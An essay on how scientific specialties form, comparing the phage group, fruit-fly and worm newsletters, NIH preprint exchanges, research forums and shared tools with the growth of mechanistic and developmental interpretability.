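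The group's members then moved into neighbouring fields. In the early 1950s Delbrück began studying the senses in a fungus called *Phycomyces*. The foreword to Mark Adams's textbook on phages describes phage research as so interwoven with other fields that it was hard to present as a unit. In the mid-1960s, as Chisholm recounts, many of the group's members took up development, behaviour and the nervous system. Seymour Benzer moved to fruit flies, Sydney Brenner to a nematode worm, and George Streisinger to zebrafish. Phage research continued after the group dispersed, and its annual meetings drew hundreds of participants until 1981.

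### Mullins's four stages

Mullins (1972), in *The development of a scientific specialty*, divided this history into stages by who talked to, wrote with, taught or worked beside whom. The table matches the stages to the phage group's history. The dates are approximate, and the head counts come from the histories above, not from Mullins.

| Stage | How to recognise it | The phage group |
|---|---|---|
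| Loose group | At least two established scientists see a problem in the same new way. They may never have met. | Mid-1930s to about 1945. Delbrück and Luria met in 1940, and Hershey joined them in 1943. |
| Network | Pairs and trios talk regularly and recruit others, but the partners keep changing. | From about 1945. Eight people came to the first phage meeting in 1947. |
| Cluster | Members know they are a group, and outsiders have a name for it. Typically three or more researchers with doctorates work alongside students in one or a few places. | From about 1950, around Caltech and Cold Spring Harbor. About 130 people had taken the summer course by 1954. |
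| Specialty | Institutions regularly train people for the work and hire them to do it. | By the 1960s. Hundreds of people came to the annual meetings. |

A network needs a research success to develop further, and in its later phase its members usually agree on a statement of what they will work on and how. A cluster becomes a specialty when its students are good enough to get jobs elsewhere. The students scatter, the specialty gains regular posts, and its members no longer feel part of a small community.

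Mullins thought most groups never get this far and have no effect on the course of science. He suspected the main reason was that their members move from one experiment to the next without a theory for judging which ones matter. A group with a programme can still fail if it has no place to train students, no money, or nobody to organise it. Even a cluster is fragile, because it depends on personal contacts that end when people change jobs.

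Mullins also published a comparison of several such groups with Belver Griffith in the same year. Hackett, Parker and colleagues (2017), in *The Social and Epistemic Organization of Scientific Work*, summarise the result as showing that small, highly emotional groups whose members interact intensely are the primary drivers of scientific change, and that invisible colleges grow up around them. Griffith and Mullins called these coherent groups. *Mapping the Structure of Science* says only that small coherent groups can produce major changes in a discipline. This more modest version is safer, because a comparison of influential groups can show that coherent groups sometimes change a science, but showing that they are the primary drivers would also require looking at changes that happened without them.

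The emotions within a group are harder to study from archives. Parker (2025) spent fifteen years observing the Resilience Alliance, a group that developed a new approach to studying how societies and ecosystems affect each other. Parker argues that faith in the project, solidarity and fun helped members defend ideas that went against the status quo in their fields, and that remote islands were good places for them to meet. This study again covers only one group, which was successful.

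Quality Research International sharply criticises Mullins. Scientists and historians identified the phage group as a group only in retrospect, so its boundaries depend partly on who later became famous. Mullins also extended his model to sociology at the University of Chicago, and his account of that case contains serious errors. He said that individual personalities aren't needed to explain how a group moves from one stage to the next, but this claim fits his own evidence badly. One phage researcher, Thomas Anderson, called Delbrück's recruiting a "plot". On this reading, Delbrück and some fellow physicists decided in 1933–34 to move into biology, prepared to find new laws of physics there, and then recruited biologists for the purpose.

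The group formed in the hope of finding new laws of physics. Nobody found any, but the group still succeeded because its experiments were worth doing for other reasons.

### From Google to Anthropic

Mechanistic interpretability also began with a small group around one person. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei describes Chris Olah as one of the first people to attempt a systematic programme for understanding all the parts of neural networks. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which he founded with Olah and others, and he says his account reflects what he happened to see at the companies where he worked.

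Olah started this work at Google and continued it at OpenAI, studying networks that recognised images. He and his colleagues found single units that responded to wheels or to cars. They then worked out how these units were connected, and found that the car unit became active when wheel units in an earlier layer were active. At OpenAI they published these findings in a series of articles called the Circuits thread.

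When Olah, Amodei and others left OpenAI to start Anthropic in 2021, they made interpretability a central part of the company and switched from studying image models to studying language models. The team had to develop new mathematics and software for this. It soon found simple mechanisms for copying text and continuing patterns, and that most individual units responded to unrelated words and ideas.

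People who had worked with Olah then took the approach elsewhere. Neel Nanda, a member of the early Anthropic team, went on to lead mechanistic interpretability at Google DeepMind and has supervised many newcomers through training programmes. Nick Cammarata, who had worked with Olah at OpenAI, later joined Goodfire, an interpretability company. By the time Amodei wrote, several large AI companies had interpretability teams, as did some non-profits, universities and start-ups. Anthropic was also investing in start-ups.

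This looks like Mullins's move from cluster to specialty, but with companies in place of universities, which changes recruitment. A professor gets new students every year, and they leave after a few years to teach students of their own. A company team grows only when the company decides to hire, and its members have no particular reason to leave. Mechanistic interpretability therefore needed another way to train beginners, much as Delbrück had needed one at Vanderbilt.

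By 2025, the Anthropic team had identified more than 30 million features, or patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, in the model Claude 3 Sonnet. It had also traced some of the steps by which a model reaches an answer. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, for instance, the model first activates a feature for Texas and then one for Austin. To test whether interpretability tools were useful in practice, one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of those tools. This is encouraging, but the flaw was artificial and the searchers knew there was something to find.

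Amodei thought the 30 million features were only a small fraction of the total, since even a small model might contain a billion concepts. He aimed to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. He also hoped interpretability would bring a commercial advantage, so his optimism partly reflects his interests as an employer and investor.

### Developmental interpretability

Developmental interpretability began with a theory and a plan. Its founders wanted to study how structure forms inside a network during training, rather than analyse the finished network. They based the programme on singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe had developed for models, such as neural networks, in which many different parameter settings produce the same behaviour.

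The central formula concerns a quantity called the free energy. For one region of possible parameter settings it is approximately

F = nL + λ log n

where n is the number of training examples, L is the average error of the best setting in the region, and λ, the learning coefficient, measures how complex the region is. An ideal Bayesian learner, one that weighs every possible setting by how well it fits the evidence, favours the region with the lowest F. Suppose region A is simple but slightly inaccurate, and region B is more accurate but more complex. B wins once

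n(L_A − L_B) > (λ_B − λ_A) log n

With an error gap of 0.01 and a complexity gap of 5, the learner switches from the simple solution to the complex one at about 4,200 examples. Developmental interpretability researchers look for switches like this in real networks, hoping that each one marks the point where the network acquires a new internal mechanism.

In June 2023, Jesse Hoogland, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Stan van Wingerden and the mathematician Daniel Murfet organised introductory lectures and a workshop on singular learning theory and alignment. They set out the subfield's research programme in July and announced a dedicated research organisation, Timaeus, in October. Within about five months, the new subfield had a name, a programme, teaching material and an employer. The phage group took from 1940 to 1947 to acquire roughly the same things.

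Researchers in and around Timaeus have since produced a practical way to estimate λ for a neural network, free software that does the calculation, and experiments that use the estimate to divide the training of a small language model into distinct stages. This is much less than mechanistic interpretability has produced, but developmental interpretability is far younger and smaller, so the gap is weak evidence about whether founding a subfield on purpose is a good idea.

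Mullins would presumably have approved of the clear programme, but it faces a risk that the phage group did not. The phage experiments would have been useful even if the physicists' theories had turned out to be wrong. Watanabe's theory is about an ideal Bayesian learner, while engineers train real networks by adjusting the parameters a little at a time. If the theory turned out to be a poor guide to that training, much of the programme would lose its rationale, although the measurements might still be useful.

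### Where small groups fail

A group that depends on one organiser can collapse when that person leaves or loses interest. The phage group survived Delbrück's departure, partly because he had already handed over much of the work. He was the main instructor for only the first three summer courses. Mark Adams attended the course in its second year and taught it nearly every summer afterwards. Mullins's data also show high turnover among members, including some of the earliest, so the group's results did not come from a few permanent founders.

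Delbrück later tried to repeat his success with the fungus *Phycomyces*. From 1965 he organised eight summer workshops on it at Cold Spring Harbor over twelve years. Each lasted about two months, and more than a hundred people attended in total. Chisholm judged that he spent the last quarter century of his career on the fungus "to little avail". The leader, the place and much of the method were the same, so an energetic organiser with a good summer school is evidently not enough. The comparison is rough, since the new problem may have been harder and Delbrück had few competitors in the 1940s.

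Members of a close group also tend to overlook the same things. Oswald Avery described his discovery about DNA in a letter to his brother at Vanderbilt. According to *Happy birthday Max Delbrück* (2016), Delbrück saw the letter in 1943, eight months before Avery published, but did not follow it up by checking whether his phages used DNA. The phage researchers mostly thought of heredity as a problem about information, which may be why the chemistry of the gene did not seem urgent to them. The group did not correct its mistake until 1952, when one of its members, Hershey, showed with Martha Chase that phage DNA enters the bacterium while most of the protein stays outside.

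The phage treaty also left researchers unable to study lysogeny, a condition in which a phage can lie dormant in a bacterium for many generations, using the standard phages. All seven, T1 to T7, kill their host soon after infecting it. André Lwoff began studying lysogeny in Paris around 1949. He had met the phage group at Cold Spring Harbor in 1946 and liked what he heard, but he had not taken the course, and he worked with a different bacterium.

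The group admitted physicists, biologists, chemists and foreigners, and Lwoff's institute became its European base. But its entrance test kept out biologists who were weak in mathematics, and a researcher who preferred phages other than the ones the group studied would have found it hard to take part in its discussions.

Outsiders face a different barrier in mechanistic interpretability, because only the company that owns a commercial model can look inside it. Amodei points out that they can do much of the work without large computers, and he urges academics to join in. Academics can apply the field's methods to models that anyone may download, but they cannot check the 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet.

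### The charge of deference

Some criticism of mechanistic interpretability concerns the community's culture rather than its methods. When Nanda publicly announced a change of direction, a long-standing sceptic replied that the community should examine its habit of worshipping genius, with Olah as the main example. The sceptic argued that deference had kept one approach dominant for years and that the disappointing outcome was entirely foreseeable. The sceptic had left interpretability off a 2021 list of important safety problems for this reason, so the doubts at least came before the disappointment. Many readers of the exchange disagreed.

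One reply was that all of society admires heroes and draws motivation from them, although it is healthier to admire particular qualities than famous individuals and their ideas. This explains the deference but does not show that it was harmless. Another participant argued that a few people matter far more than the rest, and that sociologists have refuted the claim that great individuals cause nearly all large changes, but not the claim that some individuals cause some of them. The same participant granted that the community had overvalued research driven by curiosity or theory, compared with trying the obvious method first.

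People may credit a large change to whoever gave it a label, even if it was coming anyway and that person had little influence on it. Influence and credit are hard to tell apart in the case of sparse autoencoders, the small networks that researchers use to separate a model's jumbled concepts. Amodei says that Anthropic arrived at the technique in parallel with others. That could mean that the idea would have caught on without Olah, or equally that the other teams had read his group's papers and accepted their description of the problem.

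Nobody in the exchange offered evidence that researchers held back criticism of Olah's approach, or that employers and funders turned down good alternatives because he did not favour them. Such evidence would make the charge stronger. A popular approach also attracts people for practical reasons, such as clear instructions, available software and jobs. Nanda's career counts somewhat against the charge, since he learned the approach on Olah's team and later criticised parts of it in public. But he was by then leading a team at another company, and a beginner looking for a first job might have found such criticism harder to make.

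## Informal writing: newsletters, research blogs and forums

The phage researchers could keep up with one another at Cold Spring Harbor in the summer. In a larger field, most members have never met, so they use newsletters, circulated drafts, blogs and forums to share what journals publish late or not at all. Writers can report unfinished or failed experiments there, and describe small technical tricks that a journal editor would cut. Newcomers who read these posts and drafts learn which questions the experts find interesting. Informal writing also avoids referees from neighbouring fields, who may judge the work by standards that the writer's own field does not share. However, the work can spread without anyone checking it first.

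### Newsletters for flies and worms

In March 1934, Calvin Bridges and Milislav Demerec put together the first issue of Drosophila Information Service, a newsletter for fruit fly geneticists. (Demerec later made the phage course possible as laboratory director.) According to the newsletter's own history, the preface credited the field's achievements partly to the early fly workers' policy of freely exchanging material and information.

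Much of the second issue dealt with practical matters. In *Notes and News*, Bridges and Muller (1934) proposed conventions for naming mutants and rearranged chromosomes, since laboratories were using different symbols. The editors explained that they underlined the symbols for one kind of chromosome because typing a line above them meant turning the typewriter's roller by hand. Demerec stood culture bottles in trays of weak creosote solution to stop mites from spreading between them. He also drew an ether bottle for putting flies to sleep, which readers could build from a 30-cent funnel and a 50-cent glass vessel.

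The same issue also carried negative results and results that contradicted published work. Nikolai Timoféeff-Ressovsky exposed flies to high temperatures for most of a day and found little or no increase in mutations, with 11 lethal mutations in 2,993 tests against 4 in 1,862 controls. He also found that gamma rays and X-rays cause mutations at about the same rate at equal doses, whereas recent papers had suggested that gamma rays were about a third as effective.

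The newsletter's cover forbade readers to use its contents in publications without the author's specific permission. Muller (1934), in *Concerning acknowledgements*, thought the rule should be nearly the opposite. He argued that contributors sent in information so that others would use it, and that using a person's idea without credit harms them more than mentioning it does, so a rule meant to protect contributors has to require acknowledgement. Requiring permission for each acknowledgement, however, would force researchers to write to every contributor before every paper. Muller proposed that readers should use the material freely and name its source, and should need the contributor's consent only to leave the name out. Someone who had reached the same idea independently should still mention the other person's version. Trivial details of technique and common knowledge needed no credit.

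Muller compared the newsletter to conversation and private letters, which it partly replaced. He had explained one of his gene symbols in a letter to a colleague in about 1931, and could now explain it to the whole field. The editors had asked for material "not ordinarily suitable for publication". Muller wanted them to also accept results that were on their way to a journal, if readers could use them in the meantime.

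Bob Edgar founded the *Worm Breeder's Gazette* in 1975 as a newsletter for researchers on the nematode worm *C. elegans*. It published the worm's genetic map as well as practical advice. An item from 1980, reproduced by the field's database WormBase, recommends getting rid of mites by leaving a piece of the moth crystals used in closets in the incubator for a few weeks. When printing ended, WormBase (2004) credited the Gazette with a major role in the early spread of information among worm researchers. WormBase's *Return of the Worm Breeder's Gazette* (2009) announced an electronic revival, still without referees. In *New version of Worm Breeder's Gazette*, Mendel and Harris (2016) kept contributions to about one printed page, which they considered part of its original spirit.

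In *From nematode to Nobel*, Ambros and colleagues (2025) argue that freely sharing findings and mutant strains propelled worm research to the forefront. They write as members of a successful field, as did the founders of the fly newsletter. Their claim is plausible, but there is no worm field without a newsletter to compare with theirs.

### Preprints by post

A preprint is a paper that its authors circulate before a journal publishes it. In 1961 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's medical research agency, began mailing preprints to biologists on a larger scale than any newsletter had attempted. *The prehistory of biology preprints* (Cobb, 2017) describes this programme, the Information Exchange Groups, which Errett Albritton, a 70-year-old administrator, planned with two biochemists, David Green and Philip Handler. Each group covered one narrow subject. Members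 could send in any document, and the NIH copied it and mailed it to every other member at its own expense. Anyone above the level of graduate student could join if the group's chair agreed. Members were not supposed to cite a document without permission, a rule similar to the one on the cover of the fly newsletter, but a document did count as evidence of who had made a discovery first.

The first group, on how cells extract energy, grew from 32 members to 386 in four years. By the end of 1965 the groups had 3,663 members in 46 countries and had circulated 2,561 memos. More than 1,100 scientists signed up at once when a group on nucleic acids and the genetic code opened in early 1966. Francis Crick sent that group his "wobble hypothesis" about how cells read the code.

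Crick had at first told Albritton that the scheme filled him "with horror", although he had spent much of the previous six years circulating his own informal papers in a private network called the RNA Tie Club. Brenner also declined, saying that existing informal contacts were enough, which was probably true for him and Crick. According to Green, the system also let researchers outside the United States, including some in communist countries, keep up with recent work as well as their North American colleagues did.

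Journals ended the experiment. In April 1966, members of the American Association of Immunologists, which published a journal, voted 56 to 39 at a meeting against publishing articles that the immunology group had already circulated. In September, the editors of 13 biochemical journals met in Vienna and adopted a similar ban, mostly without consulting their societies or editorial boards. Biologists needed journal papers for their careers, so few would now risk sending a preprint to the groups. In November, the NIH announced that the groups would close the following March.

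The editors objected to duplicate publication, copyright breaches and the lack of review. Green believed they were really afraid for their journals' prestige, because the groups delivered the same papers six months to a year earlier. Cobb largely agrees, but money mattered too. Each copy of a memo cost between 10 and 50 cents, and the NIH expected to spend $400,000 on the groups in 1967. The interferon group carried on without the NIH until at least the late 1970s. It had only 250 members, limited memos to eight pages and printed them at reduced size.

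Journals also had more reason to see the groups as competitors than they would have had with a newsletter. About 80 percent of the memos were full articles, and some two-thirds of those had not yet been through peer review, whereas a one-page newsletter note about mites would not compete with a journal.

In surveys of members, 94 percent of respondents said that a memo had improved a research decision, and 68 percent said that the memos saved time and money. Satisfied members may have been more likely to reply. Drafts travelled faster, but there is no sign of the increase in debate that Albritton had also hoped for. There is no archive or even a list of the memos, so a result that appeared only in a memo may now be lost.

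Physicists established a lasting system for sharing preprints. In 1991 Paul Ginsparg set up an automated email server for them, which became arXiv, where most machine-learning researchers now post their papers. By then sending another copy cost almost nothing, and publishers gradually found that preprints did not hurt their journals' prestige or income.

### From a blog to a journal and back

Chris Olah, whose circle founded mechanistic interpretability, first became known for a blog. Its articles were read more than two million times, and some university courses used them. In March 2017, Olah (2017) announced that he would stop writing his deep learning articles there and co-edit Distill, an online journal that used interactive figures and put human understanding first. Distill gave explanatory work editors and a form that other researchers could cite. Referees discussed each paper on GitHub,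 a site for sharing code, and the editors thought this made the process more transparent to readers (Distill, 2018). After a little over a year, they reported more than a million readers and an average of 23 citations per paper, though a few heavily cited articles can account for most of such an average.

Distill also had different standards for papers. A machine-learning paper usually has to show that a new method lowers a network's test loss, its error on data not used in training. Olah told Greydanus (2020), in *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning*, that the journal favoured questions about how networks work because there is "so much more to a neural network than its test loss". This mattered to students whose supervisors expected publications, since a good supervisor will steer students away from work that reviewers do not know how to judge.

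Meeting Distill's standard took a lot of work. Greydanus, who found the process frustrating but worthwhile, reread a textbook, worked through the ideas at a whiteboard, and deleted the whole draft a couple of times. It was also hard on the volunteer editors. In July 2021, Distill (2021) announced a one-year hiatus, citing burnout and the friction of running a journal. The editors were no longer sure that a journal was better than encouraging authors to self-publish.

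By then Olah's group had developed a looser format in the Circuits thread, a series of fairly short articles in Distill about one image-recognition network. An article could describe a single family of units before the group could explain the whole network. Olah's team at Anthropic continued the format on its own website as the Transformer Circuits thread, named after the transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

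The team also posts short updates alongside its long papers. In one, Anthropic presents developing ideas, some of which the team expects to publish more about within months. Others are minor points that it is "unlikely to ever write a paper about". This is close to what Muller wanted from the fly newsletter. Another laboratory can pick up an idea early or learn that someone has already tried it. But readers have to guess how thoroughly the team tested each point, and the team decides which failures to mention.

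### Forums and their costs

LessWrong is a public forum where readers vote on posts and comment on them. The Alignment Forum is a smaller companion site for alignment research. Researchers use both to propose research programmes, report early experiments and argue about strategy. Authors can receive objections on the day they publish, which is faster than journal review.

Readers of the forum estimates of how many people work in AI safety found missing organisations and a person counted twice, and the author answered them. A well-informed person can spot such mistakes from memory, but finding an error in an experiment usually means running it again, and nobody on a forum has been assigned to do that. A journal referee may not rerun it either, but the editor has at least made sure that somebody read the paper closely. A forum post may get a close reading only if its title or author attracts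 the right people.

Reputation therefore partly substitutes for review. LessWrong's moderators check new users' first submissions, but approved users can post without further review. Readers also know which authors have been reliable before. Relying on reputation saves a great deal of effort, and a reputation earned through good work is evidence of a post's quality. That evidence is weaker when an established author writes about a new subject, and reputation does little to help an unknown author with a good result.

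Outsiders may also overlook the work, either because they don't read the forum or because they don't regard a post as something to cite. Some language researchers missed interpretability work in this way. Forums are more open than the Information Exchange Groups were, since a search engine can find a post and no chair decides who may read it, but a newcomer still has to learn which of several thousand posts matter. Experienced interpretability researchers have helped by publishing annotated reading lists. The lists recommend papers and mark the sections a beginner can skip, and they also pass on the researchers' own tastes.

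### Whether to publish at all

Interpretability researchers disagree about whether results should spread, though fly geneticists took it for granted that they should. The worry is that a person who understands how a network works may be able to build a more powerful one. For example, if a team found the mechanism by which a language model learns from examples in its instructions, a safety researcher could use the finding to predict when a model will pick up bad behaviour, and an engineer could use it to design a model that learns faster. People who favour withholding results point out that AI companies employ far more engineers than safety researchers, so a public result may mostly help the engineers. They add that nobody can take a result back once it is public.

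People who favour publishing reply that most findings are too far from engineering practice to speed it up much, and that companies have other ways to improve their models, such as using more computing power. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding errors in the work and students from learning from it, and safety teams at rival companies end up repeating it. The companies with the strongest models do much of this research themselves. If one of them keeps a finding private, its own engineers can still use it, but academics and competitors cannot.

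Whether to publish interpretability findings depends largely on how often they have led to more powerful models and how often to safer ones. This is hard to count because engineers don't have to reveal where they got an idea. The answer probably also depends on the finding, since a test that detects deception seems safer to publish than an explanation of why one network design trains faster than another.

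A team could instead send sensitive results only to people it trusts. The Information Exchange Groups also restricted their membership, and their history suggests two difficulties. Whoever controls the list will leave out some people who could have used the work, as the NIH did with graduate students. Documents also leak, as when the journal *Nature* printed one of Albritton's papers without approval during its campaign against the groups.

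### AI-written submissions

Informal venues depend on a few moderators with limited time, which language models have made much easier to use up. SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, stopped taking most papers about AI in November 2025. Cohen (2026), its director, explains that the pause of about three months was meant to relieve the moderators and give them time to write a policy. The server turned papers away by topic, so it also excluded careful authors who had written their papers themselves.

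LessWrong's 2025 rules, *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong*, barred first-time writers from using any AI text. Established users could use a model's help if they added significant value, vouched for everything in the post, and spent at least one minute on every 50 words. In a discussion of the rules, one participant said that four or five AI-written posts were arriving each day and that they were much worse than the rest.

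The forum tightened the rules in 2026. Under *New LessWrong editor also an update to our LLM policy*, authors must put AI-written passages in labelled blocks, and software rejects a post if too much of the remaining text looks machine-written. The moderators see a post as a kind of testimony. A reader who doubts a claim can ask the author why they are so confident, but if a model wrote the sentence, the author may reread it and find that they do not believe it. The moderators also distrust heavy editing by a model because it can change the meaning of a sentence without the author noticing.

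Users raised some good objections to the policy. One, who writes widely read posts on interpretability, dictates drafts and has a model turn them into prose, and thought that labeling those posts as AI-written would have been destructive. The moderators answered that the posts were fine. Another user cared less about who chose the words than about whether a model had supplied the facts. The rules allow a model to supply facts as long as a person writes the text. A third user was dismayed by the policy, being two-thirds of the way through a long series based on dictation that a model had cleaned up. This user later said that the cleaned-up drafts had turned out to be "basically useless" and was rewriting them all by hand.

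Strict enforcement is fair only if the software rarely flags posts that people wrote themselves. LessWrong uses a commercial detector called Pangram. In *I spent $715 trying to claim the Pangram bounty*, Ruby (2026) ran it on 1,226 passages posted before 2020, chosen because they seemed likely to fool it. It flagged none of them, which suggests a false alarm rate well under 1 percent on text from that period. People who read a lot of AI prose may since have begun to write like it, and old posts can't be used to test for that. The test also doesn't measure how much AI text Pangram misses.

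Ruby then sampled 80 posts by new users and 80 by established users from each year. The share of new users' posts that the detector flagged rose from 16 percent in 2024 to 74 percent in 2026, while the share for established users rose from 3 percent to 6 percent. This gives moderators a strong reason to trust authors they already know, and an unknown researcher with a real result now has to stand out among submissions that are mostly machine-written.

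Formal venues also face a surge in submissions. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions in each of the two years before its 2027 edition. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* reports that submissions to two related conferences rose by 50 and 66 percent in a year, and that submissions to the machine-learning conference ICLR rose from 20,000 to 60,000. Besides bad AI papers, the committee is concerned that a model can now help someone solve an important open problem without that person understanding the problem or knowing why anyone cares about it. Such an author could not answer questions at the conference, which exists partly so that researchers can learn from each other.

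The committee adopted five rules, which it regards as experiments:

- Nobody may be an author of more than five submissions.
- Authors give their names, where many conferences keep them hidden from reviewers.
- All submissions are public.
- An author must explain each paper in a video of 20 to 30 minutes.
- Authors and reviewers may both use AI, but must disclose it.

STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require a human author to appear on screen. Reviewers do not have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. That could hurt an author whose proof is correct but who is shy or speaks little English.

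LessWrong restricts machine-written text, while STOC accepts it and tests whether the author understands the paper. Both policies are meant to ensure that a person can answer for the work. In the process, STOC has become more like a forum, with public drafts under the authors' own names. As on a forum, reviewers who can see a famous name may be more forgiving, which is a common reason for hiding names.

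The committee had expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, or perhaps many more without new rules. The public list shows 1,665. If three of the committee's 99 members read each paper, every member would have about 50 to read, so outside reviewers will do much of the work. Authors will learn the decisions in February 2027.

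## Shared tools, model organisms and benchmarks

Shared models, software and tests let newcomers to AI safety start without building everything themselves, and let researchers compare their results. Fruit fly geneticists benefited from sharing in a similar way. When they read about a new mutant in the fly newsletter, they could usually get it by post, which saved months of breeding. When two laboratories disagreed, they could check whether differences between their flies were the cause.

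### The standard fly

Thomas Hunt Morgan's group at Columbia University was mailing flies to other researchers by 1912. According to Kohler (1999), in *Moral Economy, Material Culture, and Community in Drosophila Genetics*, biologists kept flies mainly for teaching, because they were cheap, active in winter and easy to replace when students killed them. Morgan was breeding them in huge numbers for an experiment on evolution when visible mutants began to turn up in 1910, contrary to the usual story that he chose the fly for genetics. William Castle's experiments at Harvard were probably large enough to produce mutants too, but Castle was studying fertility and counted pupae instead of inspecting adult flies.

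In 1912 Morgan's students Alfred Sturtevant and Calvin Bridges began mapping genes on the fly's chromosomes. A fly usually inherits two genes on the same chromosome together, but paired chromosomes sometimes swap segments. The further apart the genes are, the more often a swap separates them, so the share of offspring with separated genes gives the distance. If a swap has separated two genes in 90 of 1,000 offspring, the genes are about 9 map units apart. Kohler compares the fly to a breeder reactor, because measuring distances precisely required very large experiments, and these produced more mutants for the group to map.

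Wild flies gave inconsistent results because their chromosomes carried hidden genes that modified traits or killed some of the offspring. Critics could take any discrepancy between laboratories as evidence that the method worked only at Columbia. The group standardised the food, the bottles and the breeding procedures. Bridges also spent about ten years assembling chromosomes from many stocks until the flies gave "clean" results, which in practice meant results that agreed with Mendel's theory of inheritance. The group had therefore partly built the theory into the flies it used for experiments.

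The group gave stocks free to any qualified researcher who asked, including mutants it had not yet published on. Kohler worked out the rules from the letters that went with the tubes of flies. Recipients had to tell the donor which experiments they planned and supply stocks in return if asked. Tools belonged to everyone, though researchers were expected to ask before using a stock that someone had worked hard to build. When the Swedish geneticist Gert Bonnier failed to ask Bridges, the others wondered whether they could trust him with more flies. When Curt Stern wanted the group to leave him a problem that both had started on, Sturtevant replied that nobody had copyright on a problem. Kohler knows of no serious abuse of these rules.

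In Morgan's laboratory, credit for an idea went to whoever first made it work in an experiment, and members could use ideas from conversations there without acknowledging the source. Hermann Muller, who had many ideas and worked slowly, came to believe that Morgan had invented this rule to deny him credit. Muller later used the fly newsletter to urge researchers to acknowledge other people's ideas, perhaps partly because of that experience.

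Kohler argues that the group was generous mainly because it had more mutants and problems than it could ever use. Morgan wrote that "Drosophila is like the air we breathe", with enough for everyone. Sharing also helped the group, because a controversial method looks more trustworthy once other laboratories have made it work. Kohler finds secrecy and races instead where only one team can win, as in the search for a new vitamin or virus. Molecular biologists also became less open when their tools gained commercial value.

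Kohler calls the fly group a peculiar case. It had a steady grant for thirty years and no rival of comparable size for almost twenty-five. Other biologists promoted organisms that never caught on, including a shrimp that Julian Huxley hoped would be a British equivalent of the fly. In 1944, phage researchers agreed on seven standard viruses, which shows that a field can also standardise by negotiation, without one dominant laboratory to supply everyone.

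### Cancer genes

A newcomer with the right equipment still needs to know which experiments are worth doing. In *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research*, Joan Fujimura (1988) used interviews, documents and laboratory observation to study how American cancer researchers took up molecular biology. Fujimura attributes this to a package of theory and methods. The theory was that certain normal genes can turn into oncogenes, which cause cancer. The methods were recombinant DNA techniques for cutting, copying and reading DNA.

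In the mid-1970s only a few specialists could use these techniques for working with DNA. By the early 1980s a laboratory could buy the enzymes by mail and follow the recipes in a manual from Cold Spring Harbor. One oncogene group received so many requests for its DNA probes, which are used to find particular genes, that a technician was making them full-time. The group then gave its stocks to a non-profit collection, which charged only for upkeep and shipping. Walter Gilbert, who had helped to invent a method of reading DNA, tested how easy the method was by giving a gene to a student who had never read DNA before. The student read about 1,000 letters in seven months, then finished the rest of the DNA molecule that contained the gene in another six. By 1986, machines were doing work that had once been enough for a thesis.

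The theory gave researchers a list of next steps. One researcher described the steps as identifying the protein involved, copying its gene and sequencing it, and added that there was always money for sequencing. A graduate student in immunology switched to studying an oncogene after a professor said, "There's the funding, go for it."

The NIH listed 54 oncogene projects in 1983 and 648 in 1987, and its spending on them rose from $5.5 million to $103.2 million. Some of this growth may be relabelling, because the NIH created the category only in 1983. But relabelling doesn't explain all of it, because NIH support for all projects on genetic manipulation in cancer research also rose, from $16.3 million in 1977 to $194.4 million in 1987.

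Fujimura argues that by 1984 people were joining oncogene research largely because so many others had. One senior researcher complained that young scientists needed quick results to win grants, so they added a small piece to a "well-plowed field" and avoided the hard problems. The oncogene theory has held up well, since mutated versions of normal genes do drive many cancers. But jobs, grants and publishable results would have attracted people to a wrong theory too, at least for a while. Fujimura studied only one case and left open whether packages of theory and methods matter as much elsewhere.

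### An afternoon with TransformerLens

Mechanistic interpretability gained a standard tool in 2022, when Neel Nanda wrote a free library called TransformerLens. Nanda had left Anthropic to do independent research and was frustrated that there was plenty of free software for running and training language models but very little for examining their internals. He took much of the library's design from Garcon, a tool Anthropic's researchers had built for themselves.

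A newcomer can start with TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, a web page where readers can edit and run the code. A few lines of code can load GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that runs on an ordinary laptop, and give it a sentence. The library saves the activations, which are the numbers the model computes at each step. The newcomer can change or delete any of them and see how the model's answer changes.

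One of the tutorials repeats a published study of how GPT-2 Small keeps track of names. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model usually continues with "Mary". A technique called activation patching helps to find the parts responsible:

1. Run the model on this sentence and record how far the score for "Mary" exceeds the score for "John". Call the difference A.
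2. Run it on an altered sentence in which Mary gives the drink, so that the right answer is "John". The same difference, B, should now be negative.
3. Run the altered sentence again, but replace the output of one part of the network with the output that part produced in step 1. Call the new difference C.
4. Calculate (C − B) / (A − B).

A result near 0 means the replacement made no difference, and a result near 1 means it restored the original answer. If A is 3, B is −3 and C is 1.5, the result is 4.5 / 6, or 75 percent. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, the parts that move information from one word to another, and a short loop of code can test them all in minutes. The newcomer learns which heads matter for this sentence, but working out what each one does takes longer.

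Usage figures for TransformerLens are limited. Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, recorded 954 stars and 216 forks for it in May 2024. A star is a bookmark and a fork is a personal copy of the code, so neither count measures how many people did research with the library. Its gallery lists eight research papers, and Nanda, the library's creator, is an author of five. The gallery is far from complete, but it suggests that early use centred on Nanda, as early fly genetics centred on Morgan's group.

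The library has also had to keep up with new models. In early versions, the maintainers had to translate every new design into a single general-purpose model. This let Nanda's code for studying one model work on the others too, but each translation took a lot of effort and could introduce errors, and support lagged behind the models people wanted to study. In *TransformerLens 3.0*, Larson (2026) announced a version that wraps each model's original code instead. It covers 48 designs and about 9,000 models, compared with roughly two dozen model families in version 2.0.

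This change also affects whether old and new results are comparable. Earlier versions rearranged a model's weights by default to make them easier to analyse, while version 3.0 leaves them unchanged unless the user asks for the old treatment. Two people studying the same model with different versions can therefore get different activations. Bridges had a similar problem with flies from different places, but researchers who know about this one can solve it by changing a setting.

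### Open models and ready-made parts

Outsiders can see a model's activations only if it is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its weights, the numbers inside the model. Users of a closed model can sometimes pay to train it further, but they cannot see its activations. Open-weight models are also easier to standardise than the flies biologists use as model organisms, because every copy is identical and does not mutate.

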